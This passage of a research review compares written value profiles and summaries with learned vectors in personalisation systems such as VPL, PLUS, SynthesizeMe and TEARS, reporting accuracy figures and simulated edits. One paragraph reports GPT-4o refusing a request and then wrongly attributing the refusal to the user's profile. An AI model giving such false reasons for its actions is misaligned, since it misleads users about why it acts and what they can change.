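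Eight shared profiles matched or beat individual ones, with 77% against 74% in OpinionQA and 93% against 71% in DICES. Nearly everyone in those groups was assigned a profile written about somebody else, and on average it predicted them as well as their own or better. So good prediction does not show that a profile is true of the person. The shared profiles had an advantage because the search chose them by how well they predicted each person's ratings, while the individual profiles were not checked this way. Sorensen and colleagues also trained a new decoder on the groups, and with only eight different texts to learn from, a decoder can treat each one as a label, much like a group number, without relying on what the words mean.

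Shared profiles might still help someone worried about privacy, which is one reason Sorensen and colleagues give for them. A service that assigns Marta to one of eight broad outlooks holds less information about her than one that writes several hundred words about her.

### The readability test

Sorensen and colleagues checked whether the decoder responds sensibly to profiles. For each question, they ran the decoder with 100 profiles and picked the two whose predicted probabilities differed most. They then showed Gemini the question, the two profiles and the two predictions, and asked it to match each profile to its prediction.

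One of the paper's examples is the question of whether choosing not to get a vaccine is moral, immoral or dependent on context. One profile puts the collective good above individual needs, and the other expresses a strong belief in individual liberty. As most readers would guess, the decoder gave "moral" a probability of 92% with the liberty profile and "immoral" a probability of 94% with the collective-good profile.

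Gemini matched 96.3% of the pairs correctly in the hate speech data, 95.5% in DICES, 94.8% in OpinionQA, 91.7% in ValuePrism, 89.8% in Habermas-Likert and 80.0% in Prism. Guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that the decoder uses the profiles and takes their words in roughly the ordinary sense, because Gemini would have had little basis for matching the pairs if the decoder had relied on length or stock phrases.

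The test was easy, though, because the researchers used the pair of profiles that differed most on each question, out of the 4,950 pairs that a hundred profiles make. The judge was also a language model, from the same family as the model that had written the profiles, and it may detect connections that a person would miss.

For someone who wants to edit a profile, the bigger gap is that the test compares two complete profiles, whereas an edit usually changes one line and leaves twenty others alone. Marta can't tell from Gemini's 95% whether deleting "tolerates profanity" would change the decoder's predictions about swearing, or whether it would also change those about jokes, insults and politics. Nobody in the study edited a profile or read one about themselves. Sorensen and colleagues list human evaluation as future work.

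### No learned vector in the comparison

Although value profiles are an alternative to embeddings, the study never compares the two. The main results and the full appendix tables cover demographics, examples, individual profiles and shared profiles, but no vector learned for each rater. Such vectors are common in this field. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Demographics* that many models of individual annotators represent each person's identifier as a learned embedding. *Jury Learning*, one of the systems that *Beyond Consensus* (2026) surveys, combines embeddings for the annotator, the content and the annotator's demographic group.

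Sorensen and colleagues didn't compare written profiles with learned vectors. One practical obstacle was that they tested only on new people, who had no embedding from training, but they could still have fitted a vector to the ratings set aside for fitting each new person's profile. Without that comparison, their results show how much a written profile loses compared with the raw ratings, but not whether it predicts better or worse than a vector.

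Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*. They trained a separate adapter for each annotator, a small set of extra model weights that is as unreadable as an embedding. They compared these adapters with prompts that contained a value profile written from 50 of the annotator's past answers. The adapters imitated the annotators better, and the researchers describe prompting as "limited and unstable".

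This result favours learned representations, but it does not show that they work better for values. The four annotators in each dataset judged whether one sentence follows from another or paraphrases it, and the profiles described their labelling habits and style of explanation. The model that received the profiles had not been trained to use them, whereas Sorensen and colleagues had trained their decoder to do so.

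Chen and colleagues also found that it takes many answers to tell people apart. In one dataset, a classifier given a single explanation identified which of the four people wrote it 57% of the time, and accuracy rose to 96% when 50 explanations were averaged. When an encoder gets only a handful of ratings, as it sometimes did in Sorensen and colleagues' work, its description may reflect the questions more than the person.

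### Values that pull in different directions

In the vaccine example, each value has its own profile, but many people believe in both individual liberty and the collective good. Sorensen and colleagues leave open what a decoder does when one profile contains both.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) studied such conflicts in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. They used a questionnaire rather than inferring people's values from ratings. 959 Americans completed its 57 items, which were based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values. The researchers selected 152 profiles that differed as much as possible, then had a language model give advice on dilemmas in which two values conflict.

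Their method selects the values that matter for each dilemma. A model rates each value's relevance to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the method multiplies that rating by the person's score for the value, measured from that person's own average. Suppose Marta scores +1.5 for protecting nature, +1.0 for achievement, +0.8 for caring and −0.5 for security, and asks whether to take a demanding job far from a sick parent. If caring has a relevance of 1, achievement and security 0.5 and nature 0, the products are 0.8 for caring, 0.5 for achievement, −0.25 for security and 0 for nature. The method then prompts the model to favour caring and achievement and give less weight to security, and leaves out nature, Marta's highest-scoring value, because its relevance is 0.

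To score the advice, the researchers had another model rate how strongly each value came through, then correlated the resulting ranking of values with the ranking in the person's profile. The correlation was 0.131 with no personalisation and 0.133 with demographics. Putting the full written profile in the prompt raised it to 0.292, and using only the few selected values raised it to 0.372. Some of the improvement over the full profile may come from telling the model more directly which values to play down. Adding trained weights for each of the selected values gave the highest correlation, 0.522.

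A system can therefore hold an accurate and complete profile and still use it badly. The remedy adds a step that the person does not see. Marta could read every line of her profile without learning which two shaped the advice about her parent, and if the relevance ratings were wrong, she could not fix them by editing the profile.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh also asked 51 people to rate how strongly particular values came through in the answers. Ratings for the selected values were only 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale than for unpersonalised answers, while ratings for the other values hardly changed. The model was harder to steer towards power, status, achievement and wealth than towards care and tolerance, which the researchers attribute to its cautious, prosocial defaults. If so, someone who values power or wealth would benefit less from an accurate profile than someone who values care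 and tolerance.

### Values a person does not hold

Many sets of values can produce the same ratings. A person who says that refusing a vaccine is morally acceptable may value individual liberty, distrust the manufacturer, have a religious objection or think it is nobody else's business. Sorensen and colleagues warn that, without further evidence, the encoder may select among such explanations arbitrarily. Accurate predictions from the decoder do not rule this out, because any of the explanations could predict the person's next few answers equally well.

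The sample profiles in the appendices contain some doubtful guesses. One of Gemini's profiles from OpinionQA has 27 statements, many of which do little more than repeat a survey answer, while others go well beyond the answers. For example, it lists scepticism about social justice movements on the basis of a neutral answer about the attention paid to slavery and racism. Another profile includes the phrase "Xenophobic or culturally conservative", as though the two were interchangeable. Several of the DICES profiles include the criticism that the rater misses subtle forms of toxicity, which is not a value. Some of this is to be expected, because the encoder was told to be exhaustive and allowed to speculate.

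In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), people judged a model's account of their own values, though it was presented as a chart and not a written profile. Twenty people, most in their early twenties and recruited through the researchers' own networks, chatted casually with a chatbot for about a month. They also completed the Schwartz questionnaire, and a language model answered the same questionnaire for them based on their chats. Each person then compared the two charts without knowing which was which. Fifteen preferred the chart from their own answers and five preferred the model's.

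On a six-point scale, the model's answers were within one point of the person's own 63.6% of the time. Some errors had a clear cause. One man rated the security and stability of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because the subject had never come up. Another said being wealthy mattered to him, but the model answered that it didn't, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab. An encoder that works from a few dozen ratings can make the same mistakes, because the ratings cover only what somebody chose to ask about.

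Some participants also found fault with their own survey answers. One woman preferred the model's chart after realising that she had misread some of the questions. Another thought that, as a Korean, she had kept too close to the middle of the scale. So questionnaires, the source of the profiles in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study, are an imperfect measure of a person's values.

Even an accurate value profile can harm the person it describes. Sorensen and colleagues note that people may not want their underlying values exposed. They suggest that it might be better to let people write their own profiles, perhaps with the help of an interview, so that they can decide what to reveal. Of the 20 people in Yun and colleagues' study, 17 worried about companies compiling such profiles. Poole and Jahanbakhsh add that advice matching someone's values is probably more persuasive to them, so advertisers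 and political campaigns could use the same profiles. They want systems to ask for consent, let people withdraw it, and disclose when an answer is tailored to someone's values.

### Editing as a way to reflect

Sorensen and colleagues also offer an ethical argument for letting people edit their value profiles, based on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium. A person starts with judgements about particular cases, looks for general principles that would explain them, and then revises the principles or the judgements until the two fit together. In a value profile system, the ratings are the judgements, and the encoder generates candidate principles. The person can then reflect on each line of the profile and change any they don't endorse.

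On this view, a profile is useful even when the person rejects part of it. If Marta reads that she tolerates cruelty towards politicians, she may conclude that the encoder got her jokes wrong, or that the profile is accurate and she would like to change. Sorensen and colleagues add that people can choose their values to some extent, but not where they are born or how rich their parents are. They therefore think it may be fairer to represent people by the values they endorse than by the groups they belong to.

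The argument assumes that the person does the reflecting. In Yun and colleagues' study, the man who had rated national security 5 out of 6 agreed with the model's explanation that he never thought about the subject. The researchers see this as automation bias, a tendency to defer to a machine, though they also describe cases in which an explanation helped someone notice a real inconsistency. A woman who had said that she cared for nature accepted the model's low score because, she said, she was not doing much about it. It is hard to say whether she had learned something about her values or confused them with her actions. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), which returns to the same interviews, describes the model as having "actively mediated how participants understood their own values". To make it easier to disagree, Yun and colleagues recommend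 that such systems ask for the person's own view first, show the chat messages behind each conclusion, and give reasons for and against it.

Someone who accepts a profile after reading a fluent explanation might not endorse it on reflection, just as people's acceptance of a description of themselves is weak evidence that it is accurate. The system that Sorensen and colleagues tested also covers only half of Rawls's procedure, because Marta could change a principle in her profile but could not withdraw a rating she now regards as a mistake.

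## Written summaries and latent vectors in personalised reward models

Researchers have compared written profiles with learned vectors in reward models, a comparison that Sorensen and colleagues did not make. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between two answers to the same question, then train a chat assistant to produce answers that the model scores highly. An ordinary reward model scores answers the same way for everyone. If half of its users like brief answers and half like long ones, it can't predict what either half will choose. A personalised reward model also takes an input that represents the user, either a written summary or a latent vector that the system infers from the user's behaviour.

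### A vector inferred from a few choices

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer a vector z from a handful of a user's past choices. Their method, VPL, adds z to the formula that most reward models use to turn scores into probabilities:

P(user prefers A to B) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

Here r is the score the reward model gives an answer, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts the difference between two scores into a probability. Suppose that with Marta's vector a brief answer scores 1.5 and a long one 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model gives her a 73% chance of choosing the brief answer. With Ben's vector the scores are reversed, so his chance is 27%. Without z, the model would have to give both the same probability and could do no better than 50%.

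The system computes z from a few pairs of answers that the user has already chosen between. A language model converts each answer into an embedding, and a small network combines the chosen and rejected answers in each pair. Another layer merges the pairs into a mean and a spread for each coordinate of z. The system draws z from that distribution and attaches it to the embedding of a new answer, and a final network computes the score. The model doesn't need retraining for new users, because the encoder can compute a vector from their choices.

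Training maximises

average of ln P(the user's actual choice) − β × KL

where KL measures how far the distribution inferred for this user is from a standard bell curve, the same for everyone, and β sets the weight of that penalty. The penalty stops the encoder from fitting each user too closely. It also falls to zero if the encoder gives every user the same distribution, which caused trouble later.

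Since no large collection of diverse people's choices existed, Poddar and colleagues built artificial users from UltraFeedback, a set of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored on several qualities. One type of user always chose the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one. On pairs where the two types chose differently, VPL correctly predicted 74.8% of choices, against 49.8% for an ordinary reward model. VPL relied on the user's past choices for this advantage, which disappeared when the researchers reversed half of those choices so that they carried no information about the user.

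The spread of the distribution also shows how uncertain the system is about a user, so the system can ask about the most informative pair. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way achieved the same performance with half as many questions. A written summary has no built-in measure of uncertainty, though it could express uncertainty with words like "probably". Other latent methods describe each person by weights on a few scoring directions that everyone shares. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) tries to interpret those directions.

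### A summary trained against the reward model it serves

*Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PLUS (preference learning using summarisation), which keeps the formula but makes z a piece of text. A small language model reads two to four of the user's past choices and writes a summary of under 50 words, or under 100 for real users. The reward model then scores new answers with that summary in its prompt and receives no other information about the user's past.

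An untrained summariser often writes about the wrong things, such as the topics of old conversations. Ordinary training cannot fix this directly, because nobody has a correct summary to imitate and the reward model can only judge a summary once it is complete. PLUS therefore uses reinforcement learning, in which the summariser tries out different texts and training makes the more successful ones more likely. Each round has four steps:

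1. The summariser writes a summary from a user's past choices.
2. The reward model uses it to predict another choice by the same user.
3. The summariser receives ln P(actual choice) as its reward, and training adjusts it towards summaries that earned more.
4. The reward model trains on the new summaries.

The summariser's reward is the negative of the loss that Sorensen and colleagues used. If the reward model assigns Marta's actual choice a probability of 0.8 when given a summary that says she likes short answers, but only 0.5 when given one that says she likes good explanations, training makes summaries like the first more likely.

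An earlier method, *RLPF* (2024), also trained its summariser according to how well a model could predict from the summaries, but it kept the predicting model fixed. PLUS trains both models, which gave much higher accuracy than training either one alone. When Nam and colleagues trained only the summariser, accuracy on the UltraFeedback tests stayed between 42% and 54%. When they trained only a reward model of 3 billion parameters and had GPT-4o write the summaries, it reached 59.3% on the two-type test. Training both, with a much smaller summariser than GPT-4o, gave 69.9%.

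### Accuracy on the same data

The table shows the percentage of choices that different versions of one 0.5-billion-parameter reward model predicted correctly in Nam and colleagues' experiments. In the Pets test, artificial users prefer reading about either cats or dogs. The second row shows the same trained models' results for users who prefer either birds or rabbits. PRISM contains real people's conversations with chatbots, and its "true or stated preferences" are ratings that people gave in a survey.

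| Test | Not personalised | VPL vector | Past choices in the prompt | Untrained summary | PLUS summary | True or stated preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pets | 44.2 | 100 | 100 | 96.2 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Pets, new animals | 49.5 | 44.8 | 72.5 | 85.8 | 93.7 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback, two qualities | 58.1 | 58.4 | 59.6 | 59.9 | 69.4 | 69.1 |
| UltraFeedback, four qualities | 53.5 | 54.2 | 57.2 | 56.9 | 62.1 | 70.6 |
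| PRISM, known users | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.1 | 61.3 | 62.9 | 62.6 |
| PRISM, new users | 62.9 | 59.1 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 59.7 | 62.3 |

Text had its clearest advantage when the topic changed. VPL's encoder, which had learned to separate cat lovers from dog lovers, did no better than chance with birds and rabbits. Even the untrained summariser scored 85.8%, presumably because a language model can already describe a preference for rabbits without further training.

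The advantage mostly disappears with real people. For known users in new conversations, PLUS beat the unpersonalised model by about three points, but with only about 1,000 comparisons in the test, each score has a margin of error of about three points either way. For new users, every personalised model did worse than the unpersonalised one, including the one that used people's own survey answers. Nam and colleagues suggest that the unpersonalised model did well by predicting the majority's choice, and that PRISM is too small for the variety of people in it.

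VPL scored 74.8% on UltraFeedback in its own paper but only 58.4% in the PLUS tests. A likely reason is that in the original tests, Poddar and colleagues drew each user's past choices from a fixed set of at most 100 comparisons, much like a survey, so the encoder could learn what each answer revealed about a person. In the PLUS tests, the content of the conversations varied between training and testing. Carelessness is a less likely explanation, because two of VPL's developers, Wan and Jaques, also worked on PLUS.

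Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found another cause, called posterior collapse. When they reversed all of a user's choices, which should produce a very different vector, VPL's encoder in some runs returned almost exactly the same one. This happened at every penalty weight they tried on the four-quality UltraFeedback test. The reward model could already predict fairly well from the answers alone, so training had reduced the penalty to zero by giving every user the same distribution. The system stored a vector for each user, but the vector had no effect on the scores.

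Their repair trains the encoder so that a user with the opposite choices gets roughly the opposite vector. With a 3-billion-parameter reward model, this raised accuracy on the four-quality test from 57.0% to 61.6%. PLUS reached 62.8% with a model of the same family and size. On the two-quality test, the repaired vector reached 63.3% and PLUS reached 66.9%. The comparison is rough because the unpersonalised scores differ between the two papers, but it suggests that a good part of PLUS's lead over VPL on the four-quality test came from a fault in VPL's training rather than its use of a vector.

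Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) compared written descriptions with vectors in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, using choices from 854 real users of PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. In their system, a language model guesses which answer a user chose and explains why. The system discards explanations that led to wrong guesses, uses the rest to write a description of the user, called a persona, and adds a few of the user's most informative past choices.

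With an 8-billion-parameter model, the persona and examples predicted 61.6% of choices on Chatbot Arena, compared with 54.9% for VPL. On PRISM, VPL was more accurate, at 58.2% compared with 55.2%. The Chatbot Arena result is less certain because it comes from far fewer comparisons. VPL also had the advantage of being trained on the data, while the persona was only added to a prompt. An ordinary reward model, trained on a larger set of choices with no information about individuals, was more accurate than both, at 68.3% on Chatbot Arena and 64.3% on PRISM. Adding personas and examples to that model gave 69.7% and 62.7%, changes too small to distinguish from chance.

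On its own, the readable persona helped the smaller model but not the larger one. With a model of 70 billion parameters, accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 56.7% with no personal information, 53.7% with the persona alone and 62.0% with the examples alone. Adding the persona to the examples made no difference. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the persona alone raised accuracy from 53.7% to 57.4%. If a service used the larger model and showed Marta only her persona, she could not edit the examples, which were the part that improved accuracy.

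### Giving a summary to another model

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *POPI* that a second model usually cannot use someone's latent vector without further training or some way of matching the two models' coordinates. Radlinski and colleagues had proposed sharing written summaries between services but had not tested whether a summary would help a second model.

Nam and colleagues gave PLUS summaries to two OpenAI models that had taken no part in the training, and the summaries helped GPT-4o much more than the more capable GPT-4.1. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting choices rose from 65.9% to 72.1% for new PRISM users and from 52.2% to 73.0% on controversial topics. GPT-4.1 gained about three points on controversial topics and nothing for new users, where it scored 74.35% with or without the summary.

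The researchers also had the two models write answers with and without a summary. A reward model that was given each person's survey ratings judged the answers, and the personalised version won 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for GPT-4.1. But a model of that kind had predicted only 62.3% of new users' real choices, and the judge may also have favoured answers that simply mentioned the person's priorities. One personalised answer about welfare cuts referred to the importance the user placed on "safety and constructive advice". These results show that the summaries changed the answers in a direction that fits the survey, but not that people would have liked the new answers better.

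Other work supports the claim that text transfers between models. Ryan and colleagues found that prompts created with a small model could improve the predictions of larger ones, although those prompts contained example choices as well as a persona. Chen, Liu and colleagues report that POPI's trained summaries generally worked with other models, including commercial ones that outsiders cannot retrain.

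*Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on transfer. Its summariser, AlignXplore+, trains on choices of books and news articles as well as chatbot answers, and its reward is the probability that a separate model assigns to the user's actual choice. An early summary is also rewarded if it is a good basis for later ones, because the system updates the old summary with new behaviour instead of starting again from the full history. In principle, a correction by Marta could survive these updates. Liu and colleagues report gains of 0.76 to 8.70 percentage points, depending on the task and on the model that received the summary.

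### Does training make summaries misleading?

The rewards in these systems depend on prediction. Chen, Liu and colleagues show that the quantity POPI minimises has two parts: how poorly the answering model uses the summary, and how little the summary reveals about the user's choices. Neither part measures whether the user would understand the summary or agree with it. In the two-quality UltraFeedback test, the summariser only has to indicate to the reward model which of two types a user belongs to. Because the two models train together, any two distinct phrases could identify the types. Radlinski and colleagues had warned that words might drift from their ordinary meaning in this way.

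The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving too far from the original language model's way of writing. Chen, Liu and colleagues include one partly to keep the summaries interpretable. Nam and colleagues also use one but found that a much weaker penalty worked better on Pets and PRISM. This suggests that keeping the wording ordinary can make prediction worse, though the researchers did not measure how the weaker penalty affected readability.

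POPI's summaries also became shorter during training, even though the objective did not penalise length. Its developers think this is because only content that helps prediction earns a reward. The same reward could also lead to summaries that omit things a reader would want, such as the reason for a preference or the evidence behind it.

The transfer results are good evidence that the models had not developed a private code, because GPT-4o could only interpret the summaries as ordinary English and they still improved its predictions. But Nam and colleagues tested this on PRISM, where training the summariser had added only 1.6 points to the reward model's accuracy for known users. They did not give GPT-4o the summaries from the two-quality UltraFeedback test, where training had added 9.5 points and a code would have been most useful. They also did not check whether GPT-4o did better with summaries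 from the trained summariser than with those from an untrained one.

The examples in the paper are readable but not always accurate or clear. For one cat lover, an untrained summariser wrote vaguely about affectionate and playful pets. The trained one correctly identified an interest in cats, but added "excluding topics related to dogs or human effects". A user who chose cats over dogs has not asked to exclude dogs, and the meaning of "human effects" is unclear. One PRISM summary includes the phrase "the assistant prefers clear explanations", though the preference should be the user's. Another lists charity comparisons and architectural advice, although the summariser's instructions were to ignore particular topics. These faults don't necessarily make the predictions worse, so training does little to remove them.

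A readable summary can also lead the assistant to give a false reason for what it does. GPT-4o declined a user's request for the most offensive thing possible both with and without a summary, but with the summary it attributed the refusal to the user's preferences. A user who read that explanation might try to change the behaviour by editing the profile, which would probably have no effect.

Ryan and colleagues tested whether their personas accurately described the users. PRISM users had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona strongly matched what a user had written. Personas from the largest model matched their own user 56.1% of the time and a randomly chosen user 46% to 47% of the time. The difference is statistically significant but small, which suggests many of the personas would fit almost anyone. For the two smaller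 models, the difference was not significant.

*PREDICT* (2024) describes a method that splits an inferred profile into separate preferences and checks each one against the user's past examples. A language model rates, on a five-point scale, whether each example confirms or contradicts the preference. If Marta's profile said she liked short, formal answers, the system could keep "short" and drop "formal". This would catch claims that conflict with her behaviour, but not a wrong explanation that fits it.

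All of these checks rely on language models. Neither Nam and colleagues nor Ryan and colleagues had people check, edit or rate the summaries written about them. Nam and colleagues suggest showing people their summaries and inviting them to edit them, or to consider where their choices differ from what they say they want. They did not test whether editing a line would change the reward model's scores as the user intended.

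## TEARS, a recommender that mixes a written summary with a hidden vector

In *TEARS*, Penaloza, Wu and Gouvert (2025) built a film and book recommender on the plan that Radlinski and colleagues had proposed. With only a written summary of each person, it generally recommended less accurately than standard systems that use learned vectors. They therefore added a vector computed from the person's ratings, and a single number sets the balance between the summary and the vector. The vector restores the lost accuracy, but it doesn't change when the person edits the summary.

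### Two encoders and one decoder

A language model, either GPT-4-turbo or LLaMA 3.1, writes the summary from up to 50 of a person's ratings and the titles and genres of the rated items. The prompt specifies about 200 words on what the person likes and dislikes, without titles or ratings. The summaries average about 170 words with GPT-4-turbo and 180 with LLaMA. The same ratings can produce noticeably different summaries between runs, especially for people with long histories, so some of what Marta reads about herself would be due to chance.

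A text encoder, based on a small language model called T5, turns the summary into a vector. A second encoder turns the person's ratings into another vector of the same length. This history encoder comes from a variational autoencoder, a collaborative-filtering model that compresses someone's ratings into a short vector and then tries to recover from it which items they liked. Penaloza and colleagues tried three existing models of this kind. A shared decoder then scores every item in the catalogue from a mixture of the two vectors:

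z = α z(text) + (1 − α) z(history)

TEARS uses only the summary at α = 1 and only the ratings at α = 0. Training fixes α at 0.5, but the service or the user can change it afterwards.

The training loss has three parts. The recommendation part is high when the decoder gives a low probability to items the person liked. The system computes this part separately for the text vector, the history vector and the mixture, so the decoder learns to work with all three.

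The alignment part pulls the two vectors together using optimal transport, which finds the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. Each encoder produces a mean and a spread for every coordinate. Each coordinate then adds to the loss the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two spreads. For example, means of 0.8 and 0.5 and spreads of 0.3 and 0.1 add 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13. Training leaves the history encoder frozen, so only the text vector moves.

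The last part keeps the text vector's distribution close to a standard bell curve, much like the penalty in VPL.

### What text alone costs

The table gives recall at 20, which compares the top 20 recommendations with items the person rated highly but that were withheld from the system. A perfect list scores 1. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for GPT-4-turbo's summaries and the second for LLaMA's. Genre counts are the share of each genre among the items a person liked. RecVAE is the strongest of the three vector models on Netflix.

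| Input | MovieLens films | Netflix films | Goodbooks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary, not aligned | 0.267 / 0.259 | 0.465 / 0.452 | 0.145 / 0.143 |
| Genre counts, not aligned | 0.276 | 0.471 | 0.153 |
| Summary, aligned with RecVAE (α = 1) | 0.293 / 0.307 | 0.471 / 0.483 | 0.152 / 0.150 |
| Genre counts, aligned with RecVAE (α = 1) | 0.282 | 0.485 | 0.156 |
| History vector only (RecVAE) | 0.300 | 0.515 | 0.171 |
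| Summary and history, best α | 0.307 / 0.319 | 0.517 / 0.518 | 0.175 / 0.173 |

On Netflix, the unaligned summaries scored 10% to 12% below the history vector. The 170-word summaries also scored below the genre counts, which are just 15 labelled numbers. People can read and adjust genre counts too, but the counts can't represent a liking for a theme or a kind of plot.

Alignment closed about half of the Netflix gap for LLaMA's summaries without changing the summaries. That half must therefore have come from how the recommender used the text, not from information missing from it.

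Text summaries did relatively well on MovieLens, where many people had rated fewer films. Penaloza and colleagues also varied the number of ratings behind each summary, from 10 to 100, for 78 Netflix users. With more ratings, the unaligned text recommender generally got worse, while recommendations from a history vector improved. The researchers suspect that summaries of long histories become vaguer, which would fit Radlinski and colleagues' expectation that a length limit hurts people with long histories most.

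On Netflix, the mixture beats the history vector by only 0.002 or 0.003, and a mixture that uses genre counts instead of the summary also reached 0.517. On the other two datasets, summaries added something that genre counts did not.

Even these gains did not carry over to three larger datasets. Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, a team that includes two of TEARS's developers, tested it on clothes, songs and films in a follow-up paper, *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026). With α at 0.5, TEARS did worse than the vector models it was built on. In one comparison, its recall at 20 was 0.411 for films, against 0.438 for the vector model, and 0.260 for songs, against 0.352. This test was harder than the original, in which the researchers chose the best α for each dataset.

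With text alone, the follow-up's own recommender, CCBR, matched one of the vector models on films but had about a third less recall than another on songs. The song catalogue has some 31,000 entries, and a paragraph about someone's taste in music can't do much to narrow them down to a few. A better text encoder improved the song results by 14% on average, so here too, putting taste into words accounted for only part of the loss.

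### Three simulated edits

Penaloza and colleagues simulated three ways of editing a summary. Language models made all the edits, so the results show how the recommender responds to fluent rewriting but not whether people can steer it.

The largest edit swaps a person's favourite and least favourite genres. The language model identifies both from the summary, then rewrites it to match. In one example, a summary describing a lover of drama who disliked some horror films is changed to describe a horror fan with little patience for drama.

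To measure the effect, the researchers score how prominent each genre is in the top 20. Each item of that genre adds 1 / log₂(i + 1), where i is its rank, and they divide the sum by the total for a list made up entirely of that genre. In a list of three films with one horror film in second place, horror scores 0.63 / (1 + 0.63 + 0.5) = 0.30. The table shows how much the swap raised the score of the genre that had been the least favourite, using the RecVAE version of TEARS with GPT-4-turbo's summaries.

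| Dataset | Rise at α = 1 | Rise at α = 0.5 | α with the best accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MovieLens | 0.391 | 0.150 | 0.425 |
| Netflix | 0.157 | 0.069 | 0.16 |
| Goodbooks | 0.417 | 0.175 | 0.16 |

Users gain more control as α increases. At α = 0.5, the edit has only about 40% of its full effect, and on Netflix and Goodbooks accuracy peaks at a much lower α. The researchers conclude that TEARS can improve accuracy while giving users control, but the best accuracy and the strongest control come at different settings. On Netflix, moving from the most accurate setting to full control lowers recall from 0.517 to 0.471.

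The trade-off is milder in some versions. On MovieLens, with a vector model called MacridVAE, accuracy was highest at α = 0.5. Recall was 0.323, compared with 0.301 for the vector alone, and the swap still raised the least favourite genre's score by 0.357.

Control also depends on how the developers train the system. In another MovieLens test at α = 1, the swap raised the genre's score by 0.740 with alignment and 0.410 without it. When the researchers trained both encoders instead of freezing the history encoder, the rise fell to 0.027, so a user could still have read the summary, but editing it would have had almost no effect.

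The researchers also tested a smaller edit, meant to move one item up the list. They picked an item that the recommender had ranked between 100th and 500th, had the language model describe its plot or themes in five words, and replaced a sentence in the summary with those words. At α = 1, the item typically rose by tens of places. In one case, the words "self-worth, community, sacrifice, redemption, family" moved *It's a Wonderful Life* from 259th to 235th, where a viewer would still be unlikely to come across it.

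The new words also replaced a sentence about personal growth, unconventional relationships and comic misadventures, which the viewer may have wanted to keep. The researchers tracked only the target item, so we can't tell much from the test about whether the edits changed other recommendations too. Some edits pushed the target down instead of up. In one version of the book recommender, it fell by an average of 33 places because of a few very large drops, and the researchers left the worst cases out when they plotted the result.

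In the last task, a short instruction such as "More action movies" replaces the summary, and the recommender mixes it with the history vector at α = 0.5. This raised the requested genre on all three datasets, though only slightly on Netflix. "Less action movies" was harder because mentioning a genre tended to raise it, so the instruction could produce more action films. To fix this, the researchers had to subtract the text vector from the history vector instead of adding it. They suggest that a separate classifier could detect which operation a request needs. Öncel and colleagues found a similar problem in CCBR, where changing "enjoys" to "dislikes" worked consistently only after training on summaries that included dislikes.

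### What an edit cannot remove

Suppose Marta's nephew watches cartoons on her account, so her summary says she loves them, and she edits it to say she dislikes them. If we simplify the decoder to a dot product, a film's score is a weighted average of a text score and a history score. Her edit lowers a new cartoon's text score from 2 to −1, but its history score stays at 2.

- At α = 1, the cartoon's total is −1.
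- At α = 0.5, it is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5.
- At α = 0.16, it is 0.16 × (−1) + 0.84 × 2 = 1.52.

At the lowest setting, the text score would have to fall to −10.5 to bring the total down to zero. Marta might partly offset her nephew's viewing with stronger wording, but she cannot delete it by editing the summary. For any α below 1, his viewing still affects the total through the history vector, and the summary does not show this.

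Alignment training moves the text vector towards the history vector, so the history vector comes to resemble the unedited summary. When Marta corrects the summary, the history vector then has the awkward side effect of pulling her recommendations back towards what she removed.

The value of α does not measure how much the hidden channel matters, because one vector may be longer than the other and the real decoder can be more complicated than a dot product. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, test this more directly in concept-based models with a side connection. They run the model normally, run it again with the side information replaced by values that do not depend on the input, and count how often the prediction stays the same. For TEARS, one could replace Marta's history vector with an average over all users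 and compare the two lists of recommendations. If 12 of her top 20 films stayed, the overlap would be 60%. Penaloza and colleagues report no such figure. In Debot and Marra's experiments, models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side connection, and penalizing that reliance during training made human corrections more effective.

TEARS users could address this objection by setting α to 1 themselves. The decoder would then get information about Marta's tastes only from the summary. This is close to Radlinski and colleagues' suggestion that each person should choose how much quality to give up for scrutability. But the choice is only meaningful if the service explains what the setting does, and a service that sets α for accuracy will usually choose a value below 1. CCBR has a starker version of this choice, since for people with a known history it can replace the text representation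 with one computed from that history. Its developers recommend doing so for higher accuracy.

### BLUE, which trains the summary to suit the vectors

TEARS adapts the text encoder and leaves the summary as the language model wrote it. BLUE, described in *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), instead trains the model that writes the profile. A separate embedding model converts the profile and every item's description into vectors, and BLUE ranks items by how closely their vectors match the profile's.

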